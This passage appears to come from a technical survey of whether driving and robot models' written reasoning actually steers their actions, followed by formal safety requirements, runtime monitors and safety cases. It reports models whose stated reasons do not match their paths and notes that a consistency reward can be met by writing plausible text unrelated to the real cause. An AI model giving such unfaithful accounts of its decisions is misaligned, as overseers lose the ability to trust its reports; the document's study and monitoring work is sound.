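The second experiment changed the images and let the model write new reasoning. Manalu and colleagues marked the object that a model had named as relevant, such as a stopped truck, in every camera view and erased it with image-editing software. They chose a program that also removes shadows and reflections, which could otherwise reveal the truck. Five people rated a sample of its edits at 4.61 out of 5 on average. The final set covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

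None of the models kept citing an object after it was removed from the images. This is encouraging evidence that the text depends on the images, but the test is fairly easy to pass, since a model would fail only by citing, for example, a truck that was no longer there. The test also doesn't show whether the truck caused the original manoeuvre.

The new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but don't report how often they occurred.

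### Left, right and bends in the road

They also compared unedited text with unedited paths. Whenever a model's reasoning committed it to moving left or right, they checked which side its path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
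| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

For the Alpamayo models, the text predicted which side the path would end on about as well as a coin toss would have. But the endpoint is a poor measure of a small movement. A car that travels at 10 m/s and plans 6.4 seconds ahead, as Alpamayo does, has a planned path 64 m long. If the road bends to the right with a radius of 500 m, the path ends about 64²/(2 × 500) = 4.1 m to the right of the car's starting direction. A car that nudged half a metre to the left within its lane would still end well to the right. A car that moves around a parked truck and then returns to the middle of its lane may end on neither side.

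Bends and returns to the lane could fully explain the result only if they hid the stated movement in nearly every scene. Suppose Alpamayo-1.5 always does what it writes, but these effects make the final side random in a share *q* of the scenes. The expected score is then 1 − *q*/2. Even if *q* were 1, that would be 50%, slightly above the observed 46%. Allowing for chance in a sample of 155, *q* would still have to be above roughly 0.9.

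AutoVLA's 89% on the same dataset is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because AutoVLA receives driving instructions and its text may mention a side mainly when it is about to turn, which the endpoint measures well. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended a median of 7 m apart, which suggests turns rather than nudges. For Alpamayo-1.5, the difference was 0.01 m. It should have been larger if Alpamayo-1.5 usually carried out its nudges on fairly straight roads and held them to the end of the path.

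The measure could therefore account for a large part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it. The 84 mismatches aren't necessarily 84 cases in which the car did the opposite of what it wrote. Measuring each path relative to its lane would separate the two explanations. This objection doesn't apply to the stopped-truck example, because the road was the same in both versions of the scene.

### Evidence that the text steers the car

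Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), working at Uber, judge Alpamayo-1.5 more favourably in *VLADriveBench*. They replaced the reasoning of three models while the models drove in the CARLA simulator. As a control, they removed each model's own text and put it back, which changed nothing.

On an empty road, false text about a pedestrian shortened the distance Alpamayo-1.5 planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 m, and false text about a car shortened it by 0.39 m. Text telling it to accelerate lengthened the distance by 0.08 m. These changes are small, but they add up because the car replans many times and each plan affects where the next begins. After 5.9 seconds of driving with the false text about a car, it was 20.1 m behind its normal position. On another route, the model hallucinated obstacles and got stuck in all four trials. With the text telling it to accelerate, it finished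 every time.

ORION gave almost the opposite result. Its path clearly responds to the text, but not to what the text means. *ORION* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, presents examples in which the path follows the written instruction. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, however, the only handwritten text that made ORION brake more than usual was the one telling it to accelerate. They then found a passage written by ORION that did cause braking and inserted it throughout a drive. It shortened the planned distance in 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 m on average. With the words in random order, the figures were 81.4% and 0.429 m. A string that repeated the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect, at 0.846 m.

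Comparing ORION's text with its driving would not alone have revealed this. The two agreed in 74–100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance, and often more than Alpamayo-1.5's did, probably because ORION's text and path respond separately to the same images. Alpamayo often scored worse near an obstacle because it had already slowed to a crawl while its text still called for braking.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, also found that reasoning can affect action. When the experimenters corrupted the instruction given to a VLA, the model wrote its reasoning from the bad instruction, and its success rate fell by 85.8 percentage points to 11.5%. When they kept the bad instruction but inserted the correct reasoning, success rose to 59.3%, recovering a little over half of the loss. The study had preregistered a prediction that success would then be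 only 5 to 15 points below its original rate, but it was 38 points below. A plausible explanation is that the instruction also influences the robot's movements directly, not just through the written reasoning.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The two sets of driving tests agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning of its text, that Alpamayo-R1 does so less, and that ORION responds mainly to other features of the text. Manalu and colleagues divide the text's effect by the effect of blanking the cameras, while Nguyen and colleagues divide it by its normal variation and let it accumulate over a drive. A modest effect on each plan can therefore look weak on the first scale and strong on the second.

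The two studies also test different things. *VLADriveBench* inserts text only about braking and accelerating, so its results can't contradict the finding about left and right. It also uses simulated streets, which differ from the real-world recordings Alpamayo was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this difference probably weakened the model's use of images and made the text more influential, so they treat their effect sizes as upper bounds. Manalu and colleagues used real scenes in the format Alpamayo was built for.

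*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the camera images in 1,996 scenes and recorded how Alpamayo-R1's sentence and path changed. The path deviated by an average of 4.1 m when the sentence stayed exactly the same and 21.8 m, or 5.3 times as much, when even one word changed. These distances combine the deviations at all 64 points of the path, so 21.8 m would mean about 2.7 m at each point if the deviations were spread evenly.

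A changed sentence is a useful warning sign, but it may not be what changed the path, because noise may damage image features that both the language model and the path decoder use. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the relationship a correlation. When they limited the model's text to a single token, its average path error increased from 2.06 to 2.33 m. This suggests that writing helps the model drive, but the benefit may not come from the sentence's meaning, because the model also lost the extra computation that comes with writing it.

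In 2025, Xurui Song and colleagues proposed a general explanation, the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis. According to a summary by Manalu and colleagues, Song's team trained driving models with and without written reasoning, images and textual background information. Planning stayed strong without the reasoning or the images but got worse without the background information. Song's team concluded that reasoning was a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of planning.

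The hypothesis fits ORION well but not Alpamayo-1.5, whose driving changes with the meaning of inserted text. The experiments also test somewhat different things. A model trained without reasoning may learn another way to plan just as well, but that doesn't show that a model trained with reasoning ignores that reasoning.

### What made Alpamayo-1.5 more responsive

Alpamayo-1.5 responded three to five times as strongly as Alpamayo-R1 in the simulated tests. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. They say Alpamayo-1.5 was trained this way specifically to align its text and actions. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026) confirms that the model had reinforcement learning after its initial training.

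Papers disagree about whether R1 was trained with reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues describe it as trained only on examples, and Nguyen and colleagues also assume that it had no reinforcement learning stage. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) cites NVIDIA's technical report on R1 as evidence that reinforcement learning rewarded the model for consistency between reasoning and action. These accounts could both be correct if the report describes the full method and NVIDIA published weights from before the final stage. Both teams that tested R1 used the public weights, so their description is more relevant to these results.

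Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement. Manalu and colleagues write that the two models differ only in this last stage of training, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. A clean test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the reward for consistency and one without. The results for either model may also not apply to current products, since NVIDIA has released a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which none of these studies tested.

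### Rewarding consistent reasoning

The simplest fix is to reward the model more when its path matches its text. This discourages a car from writing "slow down" and then accelerating. But the model can also earn the reward by learning to predict its own path and writing a sentence to match. That sentence could describe the manoeuvre correctly and still give a false reason for it.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, therefore check more of the chain. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a short decision, such as "yield" or "keep lane", before it outputs a path. A second model, which they call Pinocchio, judges five links:

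- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the decision follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the decision
- whether the path also fits the justification

Pinocchio learned from labels produced by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the majority of four human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the link. During reinforcement learning, the driving model earned a reward for consistent links and for staying close to an expert's path. The results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany show the downside.

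| Training | Average path error | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Rewards for path accuracy and Pinocchio's verdict | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Foutter and colleagues report that path error rose by about 5%. Compared with training on the reward for path accuracy alone, their figures show a rise of 3.7% in Germany and 3.0% on a similar set of US scenes. This seems a modest increase in exchange for 18 percentage points more consistency, although almost four in ten outputs still had at least one inconsistent link. Gemini also judged the final results, so a model that had learned Gemini's particular mistakes would have scored too well.

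They hoped that consistent reasoning would help most in rare situations, and used image-editing software to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The new model responded appropriately in both text and path in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. This difference is far too small to show a reliable advantage, although they describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement.

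Consistency also doesn't establish faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues show that, with a perfect judge, a model whose action really came from each written step in turn would pass all five checks. But a model can also pass them by writing a flawless chain while computing its path directly from the images. Only an intervention can expose this, such as replacing the decision and checking whether the path changes with it.

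### Treating the stated decision as a commitment

*Commit2Drive* builds that intervention into training. Its model must output one of four speed decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as the speed to reach. A lookup table converts the decision into a code for the planner, and the code includes nothing from the language model's internal state. A fixed rule can also be used to infer the decision from any path. For example, a path counts as "stop" if its final speed is below 0.5 m/s, and as "slow down" if the speed drops by more than 1 m/s but does not fall to the stop threshold.

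A planner could still ignore the code, because ordinary recordings contain only one human response to each scene. If people always brake in a given scene, the planner can learn to brake from the images alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated several versions of each scene's path by changing the timing of the expert's drive, and discarded any that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. The planner then had to produce different paths for the same images, and only the stated decision indicated which path was required.

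In simulated driving, *Commit2Drive*'s decision and planned path disagreed in 1.8% of frames, measured on a subset of only ten routes. The figure was 83.5% for MindDrive, the model it builds on. The experimenters tested the link between decision and path more directly by forcing a different decision. *Commit2Drive*'s planner followed the forced decision in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27–30% for MindDrive. In a separate comparison, leaving out the artificial alternatives raised the disagreement from 2% to 25%.

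The model's driving didn't suffer. It scored 78.5 on the Bench2Drive benchmark, compared with 73.2 for MindDrive on the same computer. But its reasons are much narrower. The commitment covers speed but not steering, and "slow down" doesn't explain why the car should slow down. Someone also has to construct the alternative paths, which is easier for speed changes along a fixed route than for a robot arm choosing how to grasp a cup.

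Even when the plan matches the written decision, the car's motion may not. An investigator who compares the decision with the car's motion over the next few seconds would still find a mismatch in 52.4% of frames. The car replans continually, so it may write "stop", plan a stop and then replace that plan before it has stopped.

### When the text is wrong

Making a path depend on text also makes mistakes in the text more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on the simulated road and gave Alpamayo-1.5 text saying that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car had stopped every time without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three out of four. Even with the text, it still stopped for a car that blocked the lane, presumably because the images were less ambiguous.

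These trials are few, and the unfamiliar simulator probably gave the text more influence on the driving than it would have on a real street. But they show why a designer might not want a fully faithful chain of reasoning. The meaning of a false "road is clear" would have little effect on ORION's path, which makes the model more robust to that mistake but its text less useful to an investigator. Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting false statements before they reach the path decoder, or limiting the text's influence on safety-critical actions.

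*Commit2Drive* offers one way to limit this influence. Its planner accepts decisions from ordinary rules as well as from the language model, so a rule for red lights or imminent collisions can replace a written "accelerate" with "stop". When Zhang and colleagues tried this on ten routes without retraining the planner, the driving score fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6. But whenever a rule takes over, the record can include the exact condition that triggered the decision.

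## Writing safety requirements a machine can check and linking them to decisions

Software can use a rule to replace a written "accelerate" with "stop" only if someone has turned the rule into a condition the software can evaluate. SR-1, which requires the warehouse robot to always be able to stop within the clearance it can rely on, is still an English sentence. Before software can check it, engineers have to decide which measurements it refers to, when it applies and how a program should detect a violation.

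### From a sentence to a monitor

NASA has developed a set of tools for this. Engineers enter requirements in FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, using a restricted form of English. A sentence has up to six parts in a fixed order: the scope (when the requirement applies), a condition that triggers it, the component, the word "shall", the timing and the required response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are mandatory, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025).

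*Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) follows one requirement through the whole process. The example is an electric aircraft with four rotors, whose motors draw more current in strong wind. If this lasts too long, the aircraft may not have enough energy left to reach its destination. The requirement is that if a motor's current and the wind speed both stay above their thresholds for 10 seconds, the current must return to its threshold or below within 10 seconds.

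1. An engineer enters the sentence in FRET, with "within 10 seconds" as the timing and "current at or below the threshold" as the response.
2. FRET translates it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always, eventually or within a given time.
3. A tool called Ogma converts the formula into a specification for Copilot, a language for runtime monitors. Copilot compiles this into C code that always finishes in a predictable time.
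4. Ogma also generates a wrapper for ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. The wrapper collects the current and wind speed, reruns the monitor whenever a new value arrives, and publishes a message if the aircraft violates the requirement.

The translation forces engineers to settle details that English leaves open. In FRET, a condition that persists for 10 time steps must hold for eleven, the present step and the ten before it. The electric current can stay too high for about 20 seconds before the monitor reports anything, and a single brief dip during the second 10 seconds satisfies the requirement. FRET displays a diagram of each sentence's meaning and includes a simulator, so engineers can check whether the requirement means what they intended.

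*FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes a project on an aircraft engine controller where this kind of checking was useful. An industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in English, then reviewed the structured versions and cleared up ambiguities. FRET has a field for the rationale behind each requirement. It also lets engineers link requirements to one another, but it doesn't define what the links mean.

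As of 2022, the monitors generated for ROS 2 were not much use for a decision record, because they sent an empty message when a violation occurred and nothing otherwise. Perez and colleagues were looking into adding the time and the values of the variables to the messages. A record should also store the checks that passed, because otherwise a crashed monitor looks the same as one that has found no violations.

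*From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020), a paper on monitors for NASA's autonomous flight software ICAROUS, describes another practical difficulty. If the requirements change from flight to flight, engineers have to generate new monitors and reinstall the system each time. A partial solution is to prepare common monitors with parameters that operators set before take-off. For the warehouse robot, these parameters could include the reaction delay and braking strength.

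### SR-1 as a formula

To check SR-1, the monitor needs the robot's stopping distance. This is the distance it covers before the brakes act, plus the braking distance, plus a safety margin:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2b} + m$$

Here *v* is the speed, *t_d* the delay, *b* the braking deceleration and *m* the margin. Earlier examples used a delay of 0.3 s and a margin of 0.2 m, which gave 1.4 m at 1.5 m/s. Suppose the engineers then measure a delay of 0.2 s and increase the margin to 0.3 m. With braking at 1.5 m/s², the robot now needs 0.3 + 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.35 m.

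| Stage | SR-1 |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Moving fast past a blind rack end |
| Requirement in words | The robot must always be able to stop within the clearance it can rely on |
| Structured sentence | In driving mode the robot shall always satisfy reliable_clearance >= stopping_distance |
| Formula | □ (driving → *c* − *d*_stop ≥ 0), where *c* is the reliable clearance |
| Runtime monitor | A C program that reads the mode, speed and reliable clearance ten times a second |
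| Verdict stored with the decision | SR-1 version 3: met with 0.05 m to spare, at 1.5 m/s and 1.4 m of clearance |

The last row is the kind of link that Gerasimou asked for, because it ties a requirement to a single decision.

The requirement needs the scope "in driving mode" because its formula doesn't quite match its wording. At zero speed, the formula still gives a stopping distance equal to the 0.3 m margin, so a robot parked 0.2 m from a rack would violate it despite having already stopped. Driving mode must therefore exclude standstill. It must also exclude docking, because the robot has to creep to within a few centimetres of a pallet. Docking needs its own requirement, probably with a much lower speed limit.

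The choice of variable matters even more. Suppose the laser scanner measures 6 m of free floor, but a rack end 0.8 m ahead could hide a person. If a programmer connects the monitor to the scanner's free distance, the robot passes the check with 4.65 m to spare. If the monitor uses the reliable clearance of 0.8 m, the robot fails by 0.55 m. The formula is the same in both cases, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

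### How much room was left

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a form of temporal logic for measurements that change over time, such as speed and distance. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) explains that a monitor can calculate a robustness value for an STL formula. A positive value means the system met the requirement, a negative value means it violated the requirement, and zero is inconclusive. The size of the number shows how far the system was from the line between the two, so it distinguishes a comfortable pass from a narrow one, which a plain verdict of "met" does not.

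For a simple comparison such as *x* ≥ *c*, the robustness is *x* − *c*. Two requirements joined by "and" get the smaller of their values, and two joined by "or" get the larger. "Always" takes the lowest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest. Suppose the robot drives at a constant 1.5 m/s and takes three readings.

| Reliable clearance | Stopping distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
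| 2.0 m | 1.35 m | 0.65 m |
| 1.7 m | 1.35 m | 0.35 m |
| 1.4 m | 1.35 m | 0.05 m |

Because SR-1 must always hold, its robustness over the three readings is 0.05 m. If the robot then reaches the blind rack end at the same speed with a reliable clearance of 0.8 m, the robustness falls to −0.55 m.

The stopping distance includes a margin of 0.3 m, so the robot would overshoot by less than 0.55 m. If the other assumptions held, it would stop after 1.05 m, which is 0.25 m too far. With a clearance of 1.2 m, it would violate SR-1 by 0.15 m but still stop in time.

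The minimum also discards duration, so a robot that spends one instant at 0.05 m gets the same value as one that spends an hour there. Combining requirements can also mix units. If another requirement limits the speed to 1.6 m/s and the robot meets it by 0.1 m/s, the combined robustness is the smaller of 0.05 m and 0.1 m/s, which has no physical meaning. A decision record should therefore store a separate value for each requirement and each decision. It should also store the version of the requirement, because the value depends on it. For example, with the earlier delay and margin, a clearance of 1.4 m would have given exactly zero.

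Monitors often have to give a verdict before a run has finished, when there may be too little data for a final answer. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) extended robustness to unfinished runs. After the three readings above, SR-1's robustness for the whole shift can be at most 0.05 m, since later readings can only lower it. A single negative reading makes a failure final, but a pass becomes final only at the end of the shift. Formulas that refer only to the past avoid this delay, and Ogma builds its monitors from such formulas. *RTAMT* (2020) presents a tool for monitoring STL while a system runs, and also covers formulas that refer to a limited time into the future.

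Robustness could also help in disputes over secret crash data, like the one over Tesla's reports. Koll and colleagues designed a cryptographic method that lets a manufacturer with a secret log and an outside tester with a secret formula compute the robustness together. Neither learns anything else about the other's input. The method works on completed runs and assumes that both sides follow the protocol. It doesn't show that the log is genuine, so a regulator would still need protection against altered logs.

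### The safe-distance rule for cars

SR-1 treats whatever may be behind the rack as stationary. A car that follows another car can take into account that the one in front also needs some distance to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye published in 2017, is a set of formal driving rules that includes such a safe distance. Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, apply it to a pair of trucks driving close together to save fuel:

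$$d_{\text{safe}} = \left[v_F\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_F\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + \rho a_F)^2}{2b_F} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_L}\right]_+$$

The follower drives at *v_F*, takes time ρ to react, may accelerate at up to *a_F* during that time, and then brakes at no less than *b_F*. The leader drives at *v_L* and brakes at no more than *b_L*. The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance, and the last subtracts the leader's. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

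Suppose both trucks drive at 22 m/s (79 km/h). The follower reacts in 0.5 s, may accelerate at 1 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader can brake at 6 m/s².

| Situation | Distance the follower needs |
|---|---|
| Values above | 34 m |
| Heavy load, follower brakes at only 3 m/s² | 55 m |
| Poor radio link, follower reacts in 1.0 s | 48 m |
| Leader hits an obstacle and stops dead | 74 m |

RSS does not cover the last row, because a truck that hits an obstacle stops much faster than its brakes allow. A follower that kept exactly 34 m would comply with RSS and still crash. Requiring 74 m at all times would prevent the crash but eliminate most of the benefit of driving close together.

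RSS is more cautious than SR-1 in one respect, because it assumes that the follower may speed up before it reacts. If the warehouse robot could accelerate at 1 m/s² during its 0.2 s delay, it would need 1.58 m to stop, and the reading of 1.4 m would be a violation. Its engineers should either add an acceleration term to SR-1 or make sure the robot can't accelerate during the delay.

### Ranking rules and formalizing traffic law

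Sometimes a machine can't satisfy all its requirements at once. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks for automated driving, each a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule scores a planned path by how badly the path violates it. One path beats another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

Suppose a car catches up with a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line.

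| Path | Shortfall in the gap to the cyclist | Time across the solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.6 m | 0 s | 0 s |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 3 s | 0 s |
| Wait behind the cyclist | 0 m | 0 s | 40 s |

If the gap rule ranks above the line rule, and the line rule above the delay rule, the car waits. The decision record can show that the line rule eliminated crossing and the gap rule eliminated squeezing past. A long enough delay could outweigh the gap to the cyclist under weighted penalties, but not under this ranking. Engineers can also leave two rules unranked. If they don't rank the line rule against the delay rule, crossing and waiting both still beat squeezing past, and the car needs another way to choose between them.

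But a strict order gives great weight to tiny differences. A shortfall of 1 cm in the gap outweighs an hour's delay, even if the sensors can't measure the gap to the nearest centimetre. Engineers therefore have to decide how small a violation must be to count as none.

Traffic law is harder to formalize than SR-1 because legislators wrote it for people. German law requires drivers, as a rule, to leave enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. The core of this translates easily:

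$$\Box\,(\textit{following} \rightarrow \textit{gap} \ge d_{\text{safe}})$$

The RSS formula can supply the safe distance, but the law doesn't specify a reaction time or a braking strength, so an engineer has to choose them. The engineer also has to turn "as a rule" into a list of exceptions. If another car cuts in, the gap shrinks through no fault of the driver behind, so the formula might allow three seconds to restore it. Each of these choices is a legal interpretation, and a court may disagree with it.

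Companies are now selling this kind of translation. In 2026 Ignite, a venture of the car-parts maker Forvia Hella, announced a project with Oxford Semantic Technologies, a Samsung-owned software company. According to Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*, their simulation-based software turns traffic laws into machine-readable rules and checks a car's behaviour against them. Ignite claims this generates "deterministic evidence" of safe and compliant behaviour for European approval. Oxford Semantic Technologies' chief executive, Peter Crocker, claims the companies can see exactly why a vehicle acts as it does.

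The article includes no test results to support the companies' claims. The claim about compliance is plausible for the facts the software receives, since the same facts and rules always give the same verdict, but those facts come from perception software that may be wrong. Crocker's claim is much stronger and would hold only if the rules determined the action. If a neural network generates the action and the software checks it afterwards, the result shows which rules the car followed but not why it followed them.

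### Where a link to a neural network can end

In the seminar report edited by Greenyer and colleagues, Borg asked what happens when a trace link from a safety requirement ends in a neural network. His group later worked out an answer in the safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and a "safety cage" rejects images that don't resemble the training data. The car brakes if the network detects a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the image.

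SMIRK's main requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* divides this into two requirements on the learned component, to identify pedestrians and to reject unfamiliar input. It then links both requirements to the data, the model, the tests and the cage.

A table in the safety case connects the requirements to conditions on the training and test data. For example, the images must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 m, moving at 0 to 15 km/h. Such a link shows what the network could learn from the data, but not what it learned. The warehouse robot's training data could meet similar conditions and still show nearly every worker on yellow hatching, unless someone had thought to require images of workers on bare floor.

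A link to the model itself leads to a 14 MB file of about 7.5 million weights, and nobody can tell from reading them whether the network meets the requirement. The link still identifies which network the evidence applies to if it includes a hash of the weights. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), a preprint, surveyed 47 platforms for delivering software and AI models. By default, none of them recorded a hash-based identity covering the model version together with its instructions, tools and settings. The survey doesn't cover vehicles, but a car company that retrained its detector without recording a new hash could cite old tests for the new network.

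Test results give the most information about the network's general behaviour. SMIRK's testers used images of people and objects that the developers had kept out of training.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

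The network met the limit on false positives only with the cage. The cage also rejected some real pedestrians, which increased the number missed within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. This is still within the limit on misses, but missing a pedestrian is one of the two hazards the requirements are meant to control.

The test measure also doesn't match the other hazard, braking for no reason. A detection counts as a false positive if the network's box overlaps too little with the correct one. With the cage, all the remaining false positives within 80 m were real pedestrians with badly drawn boxes, mostly distant children, so braking would have been right. A reader who follows the link from the requirement to avoid needless braking to the 0.015% figure could easily misunderstand that figure.

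Of the four endpoints, only the cage gives a verdict on individual decisions. It compresses each image, reconstructs it and measures the difference, which tends to be larger for objects unlike those in the training data. The verdict therefore reflects how closely the image resembles the training data, not whether braking is right. The cage was so unreliable at close range that the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. A monitor for SR-1 gives a more useful verdict because it checks the requirement itself and doesn't depend on how the network reached its decision.

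### Using verdicts from service to update the safety case

A safety case relies on assumptions about conditions in service, which change. Reich and colleagues propose that each machine carry a digital dependability identity, a machine-readable safety argument. It links safety claims to the analyses that support them and lists what the machine needs from other machines for those claims to hold. Engineers prepare the full version during design, and certifiers approve a smaller version that runs on the machine.

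In the truck example, the follower's guarantee of a safe gap may depend on an accurate speed from the leader and a fast radio link. The trucks compare what each can guarantee with what the other needs, and monitors check these conditions while they drive. If the radio link deteriorates, the follower can switch to a larger gap that certifiers have already approved. Without such checks, the trucks would always have to allow for the worst case, a heavy load combined with a poor radio link. With the numbers above, they would have to keep a 70 m gap even on days when 34 m was enough.

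This selects the right part of an existing safety case but doesn't correct errors in the case. If engineers overestimated how well a loaded truck brakes, the approved gap would be too short. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to find such errors. An indicator attaches a measurable threshold to a claim in the safety case, so that data from service can show that the claim is wrong.

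Suppose the warehouse's safety case includes the claim that the robots violate SR-1 at most once per 1,000 operating hours. Fifty robots working 16 hours a day accumulate 24,000 hours in 30 days, so the claim allows for about 24 violations. If the monitors record 60, the engineers have to withdraw the claim and find out what is wrong. If the monitors record none in the first 3,000 hours, which takes just under four days, the engineers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. The 95% figure holds only if violations occur independently and the first four days are typical.

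Engineers can also use indicators to check assumptions. In the earlier example, the robot had worn brakes and violated SR-1 unnoticed. An indicator that tracks the deceleration measured at each stop would reveal the wear, and the engineers could then correct the braking value in the monitor or replace the brakes.

The 3,000 hours without a violation support a claim only about the planner that drove those hours, and retraining produces a different planner. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that conventional safety cases change little once engineers have validated the system, whereas AI models change often, sometimes outside the owner's control. They propose software that updates the safety case after each round of testing or monitoring and keeps every approved version. Their case study is a system for evaluating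 government tenders, so it offers little evidence about machines that move.

### What a satisfied requirement leaves open

A machine can satisfy its requirements and still cause harm if the requirements are incomplete. SR-1 assumes that nobody walks towards the robot. Suppose the robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s when a worker steps out 2.0 m ahead and walks towards it at 1.4 m/s. The 2.0 m clearance satisfies SR-1 with 0.65 m to spare. The robot reacts after 0.2 s and brakes as expected, but they collide about 0.8 s after the worker appears, while the robot is still moving at 0.6 m/s. To prevent this, SR-1 would have to include the distance a person can walk while the robot is stopping.

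SMIRK's tests contain a similar case. In all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, braking started as soon as the radar gave its first warning, so the system passed every test, but two scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before hitting a pedestrian who had been 15 m away. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s before hitting them.

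The second result is odd, because the two took about a second to meet, and a second of hard braking normally slows a car by several metres per second. The radar's warning may have come late, which the test would not have shown because it measured the delay only from the warning onwards.

A link between a requirement and a decision also doesn't show that the requirement caused the decision. In the sample record from the robot's stop at the yellow hatching, the clearance was 1.9 m and the entry for SR-1 was "met". With the current values, driving on at 1.5 m/s would also have met SR-1, with 0.55 m to spare, so SR-1 didn't require the stop, though a reader of the record might think the robot stopped to comply with it. The record would be less misleading if it stored a verdict for each rejected option as well as for the chosen one.

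If the clearance had been only 1.2 m, driving on would have violated SR-1 and slowing to 1.0 m/s would have met it. SR-1 would then justify slowing down, but the planner might still have slowed down because of the hatching. SR-1 isn't an input to the planner, so it could have affected the choice only through the planner's training or another component that blocked the original command.

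## Checking a decision and its stated reason before the machine acts

A component that can block the planner's commands has to check each one before the robot carries it out. If the planner also writes a reason, there are three things to check: whether the action meets the safety requirements (the requirement check), whether the stated reason is true of the scene (the grounding check), and whether the action carries out the manoeuvre that the reason describes (the consistency check).

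An action can fail any one of these checks and pass the other two. Suppose the warehouse robot's planner writes a short reason with every command. With the latest values for delay, braking and margin, the robot needs 1.35 m to stop from 1.5 m/s and 0.83 m from 1.0 m/s.

| Stated reason | What is in the aisle | Action | Requirement (SR-1) | Grounding | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody in view, keep speed" | Nobody in view; blind rack end 0.8 m ahead | Continues at 1.5 m/s | Fails | Passes | Passes |
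| "Worker ahead, slow down" | Coat on a hook 1.9 m ahead | Slows to 1.0 m/s | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| "Worker ahead, slow down" | Worker 1.9 m ahead | Continues at 1.5 m/s | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A monitor for SR-1 would catch only the robot that drives too fast towards the rack end. Slowing down for a coat delays the robot by only a few seconds, but it reveals a perception fault that could be more serious elsewhere. The robot that writes "slow down" and keeps its speed still has room to stop, but its motion no longer matches its reasoning. Even an action that passes all three checks may have had a different cause from the one stated.

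### Switching to a fallback controller

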